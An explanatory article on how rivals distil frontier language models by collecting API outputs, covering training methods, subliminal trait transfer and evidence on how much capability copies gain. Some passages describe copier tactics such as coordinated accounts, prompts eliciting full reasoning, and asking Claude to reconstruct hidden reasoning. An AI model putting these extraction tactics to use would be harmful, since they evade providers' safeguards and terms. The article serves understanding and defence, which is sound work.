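# Model distillation as a way to copy frontier AI capabilities, and the technical defences against it

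## What distillation is and what an outsider can copy through an API

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make a small, cheap model that keeps much of the ability of a large, expensive one. But the leading AI companies sell access to their best models over the internet, and buyers can save the outputs. A rival can therefore use a company's product as the teacher for a competing model.

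OpenAI has complained publicly of such copying since early 2025. By April 2026 Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models) and Google had also reported that outsiders were collecting their models' outputs in bulk. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, said in a joint advisory that distillation was the core of Chinese AI firms' development strategy. Helen Toner (2026), who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, had taken a more cautious view five months earlier in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. She thought that distillation gave Chinese developers some benefit but was probably not the main reason they keep pace. Both views depend on how much a student model gains from its teacher, which depends first on what an outsider can obtain.

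### A question, its reasoning and its answer

A language model writes tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and uses those probabilities to select the next one.

Suppose someone asks a strong model what remainder 7^100 leaves when divided by 5. Current models usually write out their working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Here the model might write that 7 leaves remainder 2, so only the powers of 2 matter. Their remainders repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 3, 1, and 100 is a multiple of 4, so the hundredth power falls on the last place in the cycle. The model then answers 1. Just before writing that digit, it assigns token probabilities to the possible next tokens, which might be 0.97 for "1" and 0.01 for "2", with the rest spread over other tokens.

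A student model learns much more from the trace than from the bare answer "1", because the trace shows a method that also works for 3^50 and 7, while the answer is a fact about one number. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes reasoning traces as a prime target for copiers.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes where a teacher's outputs fit into training, and a developer can use them at any of three stages. The first is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, which the student learns to imitate. Here, each example would be a question with its trace and answer. In reinforcement learning, the student gets only the question and makes several attempts. A checker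 scores each attempt, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to a score of 1.

### What comes back

Outsiders reach a model through its API, the interface through which programs send requests and receive responses. A request and its response make up one exchange. Every completed exchange yields some output, usually text. For the remainder question, the visible text will often include more than the single-digit answer, because customers like to see the working.

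Some APIs have also returned token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a developer guide that is now archived, covers a setting that returns the logarithm of each output token's probability, plus up to five of the likeliest tokens at each position. In the example, a copier would see about −0.03 (the logarithm of 0.97) beside the "1", along with the next most likely digits. This gives the copier more information than the text alone, because it shows which other tokens the model might have written and how likely each was. But it covers only a few of the many possible tokens, and not every model offers it. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the interface, the available settings differ from model to model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

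Providers, the companies that serve these models, now typically withhold the raw trace. In an example close to ours from Anthropic's developer documentation page *Extended thinking*, a short program asks Claude whether infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, then prints a reasoning summary (a shortened account of the trace) and the answer. Elsewhere in its documentation, Anthropic states that users never see the raw chain of thought and that a setting can remove even the summary. The response still includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which only the provider should be able to read. Anthropic explains that customers' programs send this copy back with their next request so that Claude has the whole context of the conversation.

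A model connected to tools also returns tool calls, which are structured requests to run another program, such as a calculator for the remainder question, or a search or test suite in longer work. Over a long programming task, the calls record which files the model opened, what it tested and where it abandoned an approach. The Frontier Model Forum notes that those who copy such systems want the whole way the model solves a task, not just its reasoning.

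An outsider can also use the teacher for jobs other than answering questions. The teacher can write ten thousand new remainder problems for the student to practise on, or remove the faulty solutions from an existing collection. It can also grade the student's work. If a student's attempt claims the cycle has five steps, the teacher marks it down and explains why. Grading matters most where no simple check exists. A line of code can confirm that a remainder is 1, but CNAS gives the example of converting an entire codebase to another programming language, where only a very capable model can judge whether every feature survived. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that one campaign used Claude as the grader in another model's reinforcement learning.

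An outsider has to work from the text the teacher generates, because the API does not return the teacher's weights (the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves), its training data, or its internal activations (the intermediate values computed on the way to each token). A company distilling its own model has all of these and can train the student to match the teacher's activations or its complete token probabilities.

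### Why this is not the theft of a model

Fully stealing a model means obtaining its weights. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes, which is hard but possible to smuggle out. Whoever has the file can run or modify the model, with all its abilities, without needing the team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into developing it.

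Distillation gives the copier a large collection of text, but the copier still needs a model to train, the computing power to train it and people who know how. The resulting model will be weaker than the teacher or differ from it, depending partly on how many outputs the copier gathered. Toner concludes that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot copy a model wholesale. It is, however, much easier to begin than stealing the weights. US companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights against hackers and disloyal staff, but CNAS points out that this protection does not stop someone who doesn't need the weights.

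Distillation through an API also has an older relative in security research, known as model extraction. By the account in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues first formalised the problem in 2016, when they showed that a moderate number of queries was enough to copy linear models, decision trees and shallow neural networks with high fidelity. These were mostly classifiers, programs that sort an input into one of a few classes. The simplest case shows why they were so exposed. A logistic regression with *d* input features has *d* weights *w* and one constant *b*. If the API returns the probability *p* that an input *x* belongs to a class, then

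log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w* · *x* + *b*,

which is one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns. So *d* + 1 well-chosen queries give away the entire model, exactly. No comparable shortcut is known for a large language model, which has vastly more weights and passes its input through many layers. Researchers did recover part of the weights of production language models in 2024 with carefully designed queries, but a part of the weights does not make a working copy.

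The aim has shifted too. In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues distinguished a copy that does as well as the original on ordinary inputs from one that agrees with it even on inputs built to cause mistakes. Someone building a competing product needs only the first kind, so it doesn't matter if the student solves the remainder problem by a different method from the teacher's.

The terms "distillation" and "model extraction" still overlap. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) uses "model extraction" as an umbrella term for copying what a model can do, recovering its training data and stealing prompts. Distillation through an API falls into the first category. An API can also leak information its owner never meant to return, such as fragments of training data.

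### Ordinary practice and disputed practice

Researchers at Google developed "knowledge distillation" in 2015 for image and speech recognition. With language models, the term is used more loosely for prompting one model for text and training another on that text, which nearly everyone in the field does. Google distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Black Forest Labs did the same with its premium image generator, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models into custom versions. Academics distil commercial models for research, which Toner describes as largely accepted so long as they are not building a commercial competitor.

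Disputes over distillation involve some mixture of missing permission, concealment and purpose. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under the permissive licence of an open model. In other cases, the contract determines whether distillation is allowed. Providers' terms generally forbid customers to use the API to build competing language models, but providers have rarely enforced this, according to *The distillation panic*, a 2026 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert in the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert regards the practice as a grey area in which American firms also operate. Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, first replied that AI companies generally distil one another, then answered "Partly" when pressed.

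Definitions of unauthorised distillation differ. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) defines "adversarial distillation" as any systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) limits "illicit distillation" to unauthorised distillation that is also covert and industrial in scale. CNAS reserves "adversarial distillation" for work that benefits a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction. An American start-up that openly and systematically trained on a rival's outputs against the rival's terms would meet OpenAI's definition but not the other two.

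Providers use the words "attack", "illicit" and "adversarial", which carry a judgement. Lambert, in Interconnects, objects to "distillation attack" in particular. Lambert argues that a few Chinese labs have faked identities and tricked APIs into revealing what their owners meant to hide, and that this should be called abuse and jailbreaking. Tying the offence to the word "distillation" could bring suspicion, or badly aimed laws, on a technique that universities and small firms depend on. The objection has force, but it leaves out the providers' commercial complaint that a competitor who pays full price under its own name and trains on the answers still breaks the contract. The neutral term is "unauthorised distillation", meaning distillation that breaks the terms set by the teacher model's owner.

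Even that term is imprecise. Lambert describes a common process in which a developer uses a GPT model to produce a first batch of data, trains a small specialised model on it (to convert PDFs into clean text, say), uses the small model to produce far more data, and trains a new model on that. There is no agreed answer on whether the last model counts as distilled from GPT.

The legal status of distillation is also unsettled. Toner treats the known cases as breaches of contract, with a possible trade-secret claim where distillation amounts to recreating a competitor's training data. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or simply learning, since AI outputs may not qualify for copyright.

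### The provider's problem

Unauthorised distillation is difficult for a provider to prevent because what makes a response useful to a customer usually makes it useful as training data too. A pupil stuck on the remainder question needs to see the cycle 2, 4, 3, 1 written out, and the same steps help train a student model. Removing them would make the answer less useful to both the copier and the pupil.

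Individual requests from copiers are also hard to tell apart from legitimate ones. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen copiers use, which casts Claude as an expert data analyst and asks for insights backed by complete and transparent reasoning. Any business customer might write the same prompt, but Anthropic saw tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, and that pattern exposed the copying. The Frontier Model Forum likewise acknowledges that every collection method it lists, from eliciting reasoning to grading, has innocent uses. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) therefore treats extraction as a matter of monitoring traffic, since one query gives only a weak signal and the evidence builds up over many. Toner warned the Senate that a provider who responds by tightening the rules for everyone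 will probably obstruct some legitimate customers too.

Hiding a model's reasoning trace may not be enough to prevent copying, even though copiers prize the trace and customers can often do without it. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained student models on data that anyone can easily get from current APIs, then continued with reinforcement learning, as a real copier would. The students' reasoning improved as much as it did under more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden traces. Copiers still go to great trouble to obtain those traces, which suggests that they, at least, see some advantage in having them. But if the result carries over to the largest models, the answers that customers pay for already contain a good part of what a copier needs.

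## How a student model learns from a teacher's outputs

Training adjusts a student's weights to lower a number called the loss, which measures its error. Language models are normally trained with the cross-entropy loss. If the next token in the training text is "1" and the student gave "1" a probability of 0.2, the loss at that token is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. If training raises that probability to 0.97, the loss falls to about 0.03. The teacher can supply probabilities, text, or only a judgement on what the student wrote. What the API returns mostly determines which of these a copier can use.

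### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small classifiers to reproduce all the probabilities a large one gave, including those for answers it rejected. A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, *z*ᵢ for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

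*T* is the temperature, normally 1. For example, three classes might have logits 4, 2 and 0. At *T* = 1, the exponentials of the logits are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At *T* = 4, the logits are divided by 4 to give 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The ranking stays the same, but the two less likely classes now have about half the total probability.

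That weight matters because the probabilities of the wrong classes show how the teacher generalises. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a network shown a BMW has a tiny chance of calling it a garbage truck, but that mistake is many times more likely than calling it a carrot. The label "BMW" alone doesn't contain this information. The student also learns little of it at *T* = 1, because such small probabilities hardly affect the loss. For example, a good digit recogniser may give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. At *T* = 20, those two classes get about 0.50 and 0.35 times the probability of the right answer.

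The student's softmax uses the same high temperature during training and returns to 1 afterwards. The full loss adds a term for the correct label:

*L* = −*a* · *T*² · Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ − (1 − *a*) · log *r*.

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature *T*, *r* is the student's probability for the correct class at temperature 1, and *a* sets the balance between the two terms. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with much less weight on the correct label. The gradient of the softened term with respect to each student logit is (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) / *T*, and the difference *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ itself shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*T*. The factor *T*² offsets both effects, so the teacher's influence on training doesn't fade as the temperature rises.

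In one test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still learned something about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher gave them on other digits. After the researchers raised one parameter, the student's bias for the 3 class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. A student with only 30 units per layer did better at temperatures between 2.5 and 4 than at very high ones, probably because it was too small to also learn the teacher's logits for the least likely classes, which can be mostly noise.

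A language model makes the same kind of choice at every token, so developers apply this loss at each position and sum over the vocabulary. This requires tens of thousands of probabilities per token, and both models must split text into the same tokens. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's accusations against three Chinese labs, says this technical form of distillation isn't possible through an API, which is slightly too strong where an API returns the five most likely tokens. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe methods that keep only the teacher's top few tokens at each position to save storage or computing. If only the chosen token is kept, probability matching becomes ordinary fine-tuning, as Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Distillation-Resistant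 Large Language Models*.

The strongest teacher may not be the best one, even with complete access to it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites experiments in which better teachers improved a student of fixed size and training budget only up to a point, after which they made it worse.

### Fine-tuning on the teacher's text

Copiers of closed models mostly train on the text alone. The method comes from machine translation, where Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for entire sentences. For a source sentence *s*, the ideal loss is

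*L* = −Σₜ *q*(*t* | *s*) log *p*(*t* | *s*),

where *q* is the teacher, *p* the student, and the sum runs over every possible translation *t*. Nobody can compute this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty words. Kim and Rush therefore replaced the sum with a single sentence *y*, the best translation the teacher could find in a short search:

*L* ≈ −log *p*(*y* | *s*) = −Σⱼ log *p*(*y*ⱼ | *s*, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁).

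This is the ordinary training loss with the teacher's sentence in place of a human translator's, and it no longer includes the teacher's probabilities.

A copier can train a student without seeing the teacher's probabilities, because text sampled from the teacher reflects them. If the teacher gives "1" a probability of 0.97 and "2" a probability of 0.01, a thousand responses will contain about 970 ones and ten twos, so the student's average loss will be about the same as if it had seen the probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, likewise says that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution and leads to the same objective. Training on samples is noisier, because each response shows only one choice per position rather than the probabilities of all of them. Collecting more responses partly makes up for this.

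In practice, the student doesn't need the teacher's whole probability distribution. In Kim and Rush's German experiment, the teacher's top translation averaged only 1.3% of its total probability. Students trained on such translations still improved greatly, and one with well under half the teacher's weights nearly matched it. Their predictions also became much more concentrated, with the student placing 16.9% of its probability on its own top translation, compared with 0.9% for the same network trained normally. Kim and Rush suggest that a small model does better when it learns the region around the teacher's best answer instead of using its capacity to model every alternative.

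Text is also convenient because the copier can split it into the student's own tokens. *SODA* (2026) describes fine-tuning on responses as the dominant approach when a proprietary teacher returns only text. Interconnects suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name for this method than "distillation".

When a student model is trained on a teacher's outputs, the loss rewards it for reproducing the teacher's words, whether or not it has acquired the ability behind them. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a student can pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. According to Interconnects, researchers have also seen many cases where data from a particular teacher unexpectedly made the student worse, so fitting the outputs into an existing training programme is itself a research problem.

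### Fine-tuning on the teacher's working

A student can be trained on reasoning traces with the same loss, but the target is longer because it contains the working followed by the answer. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) calls training on traces a dominant approach to improving smaller models' performance in mathematics.

A student trained on only the answer to the remainder question gets one informative token. To lower its loss on many such pairs, it must either memorise them or work out unaided how to compute the remainder before it writes anything. The trace splits that computation into small predictions, one for each line of the working, and the student can learn each from the text just before it. The student also learns to write out its working on new questions, so it can use each line to compute the next. This is an inference from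 how training works, and it doesn't establish how large the advantage is on any given task.

The loss rewards the student for reproducing every token in a trace, including the mistakes. Developers therefore ask the teacher the same question several times and keep only traces that end in the known answer, a procedure called rejection sampling. In *RARE* (2025), a method for training models to reason over retrieved documents, the teacher got up to eight attempts at each question. Compared with a single attempt, this raised accuracy by as much as seven points in 14 of 15 combinations of student and test, and left the other unchanged. Some of the gain may come from a larger training set, since extra attempts produce more usable traces. In *Aligning Reasoning LLMs for Materials Discovery with Physics-aware Rejection Sampling* (2025), a filtered set gave better predictions than an unfiltered one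 about fifteen times its size, so that improvement clearly did not come from having more data.

A trace can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Asked for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5, a teacher might correctly answer 1 but argue that every even power of 7 leaves remainder 1, which is false because 49 leaves 4. *HEAL* (2026) includes a category for such traces in its audit of training data. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (2025) adds a second filter, using another model to read the surviving traces and remove those with invented or spurious steps.

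Giving the teacher more attempts at each question does not always produce a better student. When Javaheri and colleagues allowed the teacher 32 or 64 tries per question and kept one correct trace, their students did marginally worse. Perhaps the teacher's correct answers are more often lucky guesses on questions it solves only once in dozens of tries, though that is speculation. Developers can also keep only the questions that the student currently gets wrong, a strategy listed in *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025). Even failed traces have some use if the developer pairs them with corrections.

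All this assumes that the copier has the teacher's reasoning traces. If the provider hides them, the copier can ask the teacher to write a substitute. Anthropic observed accounts that it attributes to the Chinese lab DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step.

### Letting the student write and the teacher score

During fine-tuning on traces, a student always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. Suppose it is finding the remainder when 2^100 is divided by 5, and it writes that the remainders of successive powers of 2 repeat as 2, 4, 1, leaving out the 3 that should follow the 4. The teacher never made that mistake, so no training example shows how to recover from it. The student then calculates that 100 leaves 1 when divided by 3, takes the first number in its faulty cycle and answers 2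 instead of 1.

The problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Song and Zheng give a worst case from older imitation learning theory, in which the student errs at a small rate ε while on the expert's path. Its total error over *n* steps can grow as ε*n*², because one mistake may spoil every later step. Doubling the length of a task can then quadruple the total error.

On-policy distillation deals with this by training the student on its own writing. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, had the student answer each question and then compared its token probabilities with the teacher's at every position of that answer. The loss is the average, over questions *x* and over answers *y* that the student itself writes, of

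(1/*n*) Σⱼ *D*(teacher ‖ student), given *x* and *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁,

where *n* is the length of the answer and *D* is a divergence, a measure of disagreement that is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Some divergences press the student to cover everything the teacher might say, and others let it settle on what the teacher most favours. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best choice depends on the task.

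Thinking Machines Lab uses a simple version in which the penalty for each token the student wrote is the logarithm of the student's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the teacher's. If the student gave the misplaced "1" in its cycle a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.001, the penalty is log(0.5 / 0.001), about 6.2. Where the two agree, the penalty is close to zero. In an example from the post, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and didn't account for melting. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer received only a small penalty, since it followed naturally from the earlier text. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have shown only that the whole attempt had failed. Alibaba's Qwen team reported a better mathematics score with on-policy distillation than with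 reinforcement learning, using about a tenth of the computing time.

The method requires unusual access to the teacher, which must assign probabilities to text that another model wrote. An API that returns probabilities only for the teacher's own output is not enough. The method therefore suits a company distilling its own model, or anyone whose teacher has downloadable weights.

Training a student on its own outputs also requires a student that already writes reasonably well. Agarwal and colleagues began with fine-tuned models for this reason. If the student never writes the right step, the teacher cannot reward it, and penalizing a wrong token doesn't show which token should replace it. Song and Zheng add that even a capable teacher can mislead the student after a bad start, because the teacher's predictions then continue reasoning it would not have produced itself.

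Researchers have since found a way to keep the student writing with nothing from the teacher but text. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected responses from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 prompts, then trained a second model, the discriminator, to tell them from the student's. The discriminator gives each response a score *D*, and its loss is

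−log σ(*D*(teacher's response) − *D*(student's response)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This loss falls as the teacher's response outscores the student's. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the student to raise its own score. The two models have to improve together. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the student learned within about 300 steps to exploit it with absurdly long responses.

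Plain fine-tuning produced students that shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than this method did, but the model judging them gave them lower scores. A bigger problem for providers is that this method can use the same saved responses as fine-tuning, so the copier needs no further access to the teacher after collecting them.

### The teacher as grader, cleaner and task-writer

A teacher that grades the student's attempts can give more detailed feedback than a single score. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, had the student make eight attempts at each question and collected four answers from the teacher. The teacher read all twelve and wrote a rubric of four to twelve weighted criteria aimed at what the student was missing. It then checked each attempt against each criterion, without being told which model had written the attempt.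 The reward for an attempt is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

One question asked for a whole number *n* that makes *n*³ + 3*n*² + 2*n* + 1 divisible by 2024. No such number exists, because the first three terms factor into *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2), which is always even, so the total is odd and not divisible by 2024. One attempt found the factorisation but did not use oddness to prove that there is no solution, and it earned 17 of 22 points, or 0.77. Another invented a derivation, guessed 337 and earned 5 of 22, or 0.23. A judge giving one overall mark scored the first attempt 0.70 and gave the second, which was fluent but made up, a nearly passing 0.55.

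On all four mathematics contests tested, this text-only feedback beat two methods that used the teacher's token probabilities, with the same student, teacher and questions. The researchers attribute this to the rubric being better at separating correct attempts from incorrect ones. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect attempt, the rubric ranked the correct one higher about 90% of the time, while the probability the teacher assigned to the text did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The teacher can assign a low probability to a correct solution simply because it would have written it differently. The ranking comparison used attempts at one contest's problems, so the exact figures may not carry over to other subjects.

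Reinforcement learning raises the probability of tokens that the student wrote itself in attempts that scored well, so the student need not pick up its teacher's wording. Suppose an attempt uses the fact that 7⁴ is 2401, which leaves remainder 1, and raises that remainder to the 25th power. This solves the remainder question by a shorter route than the teacher's trace. A grader can give the attempt full marks, and the training text still contains none of the teacher's sentences. The student does learn the teacher's standard of a good answer, including any errors in it.

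The student copies even less from the teacher when the teacher's outputs are tasks for it to solve. Anthropic says that some copiers aimed to generate the tens of thousands of distinct tasks that a reinforcement learning run needs. If a program can check the answer to a task, the student can practise on it indefinitely without the teacher. A more mundane use of the teacher is cleaning data. Interconnects describes most distillation as benign work of this sort, in which a model reads and refines large amounts of existing text to produce a small amount of good training material.

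Using the teacher as a grader makes the copier depend on it for longer. Hong and colleagues' method requires up to 96 verdicts per question, because it grades eight attempts on up to twelve criteria each, and the rubric has to be updated as the student changes during training. According to Interconnects, DeepSeek probably did not run live training this way through Claude, because the access was spread over too many accounts, and the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic counted were too few to matter much. The copier also still has to cover the main expense of reinforcement learning, which is generating the student's own attempts.

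### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher can pass on more than its outputs appear to contain, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. Cloud's team instructed a teacher to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a student on the numbers. When asked about animals, the student favoured owls. The effect also appeared when the teacher generated code or reasoning traces instead of numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, among others.

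The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Blank and colleagues explain this through the model's internal activations. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction, which changes how it talks about animals and slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student built on the same base model can predict those numbers better by learning the same shift, and it acquires the fondness for owls as a result. A different model represents concepts differently, so the quirks in the numbers don't correspond to the same direction. When the researchers tested directions from one model on numbers from another, the directions generally improved predictions less and sometimes made them worse.

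A student probably doesn't need to share a base model with its teacher to pick up the teacher's preference. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials on small open models and counted how often the student ended up with a stronger preference than any student trained on neutral numbers. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students did, with a median rise of 35 percentage points among them. When the two had different starting weights and a different order of training data, only 19% did, and the median rise was 0.8 points, though one student's preference rose by 61.

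The training method also affects how strongly a student picks up its teacher's traits. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they updated all its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on to the weights, a common form of fine-tuning that needs little compute. Using more distinct examples also strengthened the effect, so a large dataset doesn't protect against it.

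Unauthorised distillation can make little use of this channel. A copier doesn't have the weights of Claude or GPT, so it usually starts from a different base, either its own model or an open one. The experiments also passed on simple preferences, not complex abilities such as proving a theorem or repairing a program. A company that trains a new model on the outputs of its own earlier one has more reason for concern, since the two may share a base. A teacher's visible habits, such as its tone and confidence, can pass to any student that trains on its text.

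## How much capability a copier gains

In the spring of 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results came close to ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, much of it conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests with known answers, imitation training closed little or none of the gap between the original open models and ChatGPT.

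One test used questions that people had typed into Google. ChatGPT answered 31% of them correctly, and the 13-billion-weight base model answered 20%. Training the base model to imitate ChatGPT in general lowered its score to 15%. When the researchers instead trained it on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, its score rose to 27%, which closed most of the gap with ChatGPT.

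The general imitators had learned to answer in a confident, well-organised way, and the crowd workers often failed to notice that the content was wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its lead by pre-training a powerful base model, since imitation did little for factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. They added that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the other's behaviour without paying for fine-tuning data. This second conclusion matters more now because the Chinese companies that US providers accuse of copying train large base models of their own, while the 2023 imitators started from small ones.

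### Reasoning traces change the result

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how it had distilled R1 into six smaller open models. DeepSeek owned the teacher and had its full traces, so this was authorised distillation under ideal conditions. The training set had 800,000 samples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems and 200,000 covered writing and other general tasks, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history. The students were Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. DeepSeek only fine-tuned them, without reinforcement learning afterwards.

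DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and none of R1's traces. This allows a direct comparison between learning from a teacher and learning by trial and error. The scores below are percentages on a mathematics contest for American high-school students (AIME 2024), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH-500), graduate-level multiple-choice science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

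| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled 32B model beat its twin on every test, by about 26 points on AIME and 17 on programming. It came within about 10 points of its teacher, a model about twenty times its size. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that it also did better on mathematics and coding than o1-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI sold at the time.

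Reinforcement learning worked much better on a larger model. By the same account, it raised the AIME score of DeepSeek's 671-billion-weight base model from 15.6% to 71.0%. The 32B model seems to have been too weak to discover good reasoning at that rate by itself, though it could learn from reasoning that R1 had written out. The comparison somewhat favours distillation because it leaves out the cost of training R1. A longer or better-designed run of reinforcement learning might also have narrowed the gap.

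Shortly afterwards, *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student could gain a good deal from only 1,000 examples. The researchers chose these from about 59,000 questions for their difficulty, variety and quality. The traces came from a Gemini model, at a time when Google still showed them. Fine-tuning a 32B Qwen model on this set took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training and 15 afterwards. When the researchers made it continue each time it was about to stop reasoning, it solved 17.

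Training on all 59,000 examples gave 16 correct answers, and training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 11. The carefully selected examples did about as well as the whole collection, since a difference of one answer is not meaningful on a test of only 30 problems. A thousand worked solutions cannot contain much mathematics. The researchers suggest that the Qwen model had already learned the mathematics during pre-training, and that training on the traces helped it reason at length using what it knew.

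A few thousand well-chosen exchanges may therefore be enough for a copier with a strong base model to bring out a skill. Such experiments are limited evidence about the frontier, however, because the Qwen model had not yet learned to reason at length and could improve easily. A Chinese lab in late 2026 already has a model that reasons, and nobody has published a comparable test of how much another thousand traces would improve it.

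### Programming and longer tasks

Recent campaigns have mostly tried to copy skill in programming and tool use, where a task may take hundreds of steps. For an early experiment of this kind, Pan, Wang and colleagues (*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, 2024) collected 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to fix problems in real software projects. The record of each attempt included the files the teacher opened, the changes it made and its test results. Fine-tuning on these records raised the share of problems that a 32B Qwen coding model resolved in a standard test from 7.0% to 20.6%.

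The student was still poor at programming by today's standards, and both teachers are now long out of date. But the experiment shows that a student can learn working habits, such as running the tests before declaring a bug fixed, as well as a writing style. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its own research had found significant gains from distillation in coding, tool use and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It published no scores. Anthropic has the best access to the teacher and a commercial interest in the answer, so its statement deserves some weight but can't replace a published test.

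Lambert, writing in Interconnects in February 2026, also thought Claude had become more worth copying. Earlier versions offered little that other models lacked, but Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually good at working through long tasks. Lambert expected other models to catch up within months, much as they had in mathematics, where a copier can now choose from many teacher models.

### What transfers well and what does not

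How capable a copy can become depends largely on its base model. DeepSeek trained all its distilled models on the same 800,000 samples, yet the 32B model scored more than twice as high on AIME as the 1.5B one. A copier that already pre-trains good models can therefore expect a more capable model from the same stolen exchanges than a start-up that fine-tunes a small one.

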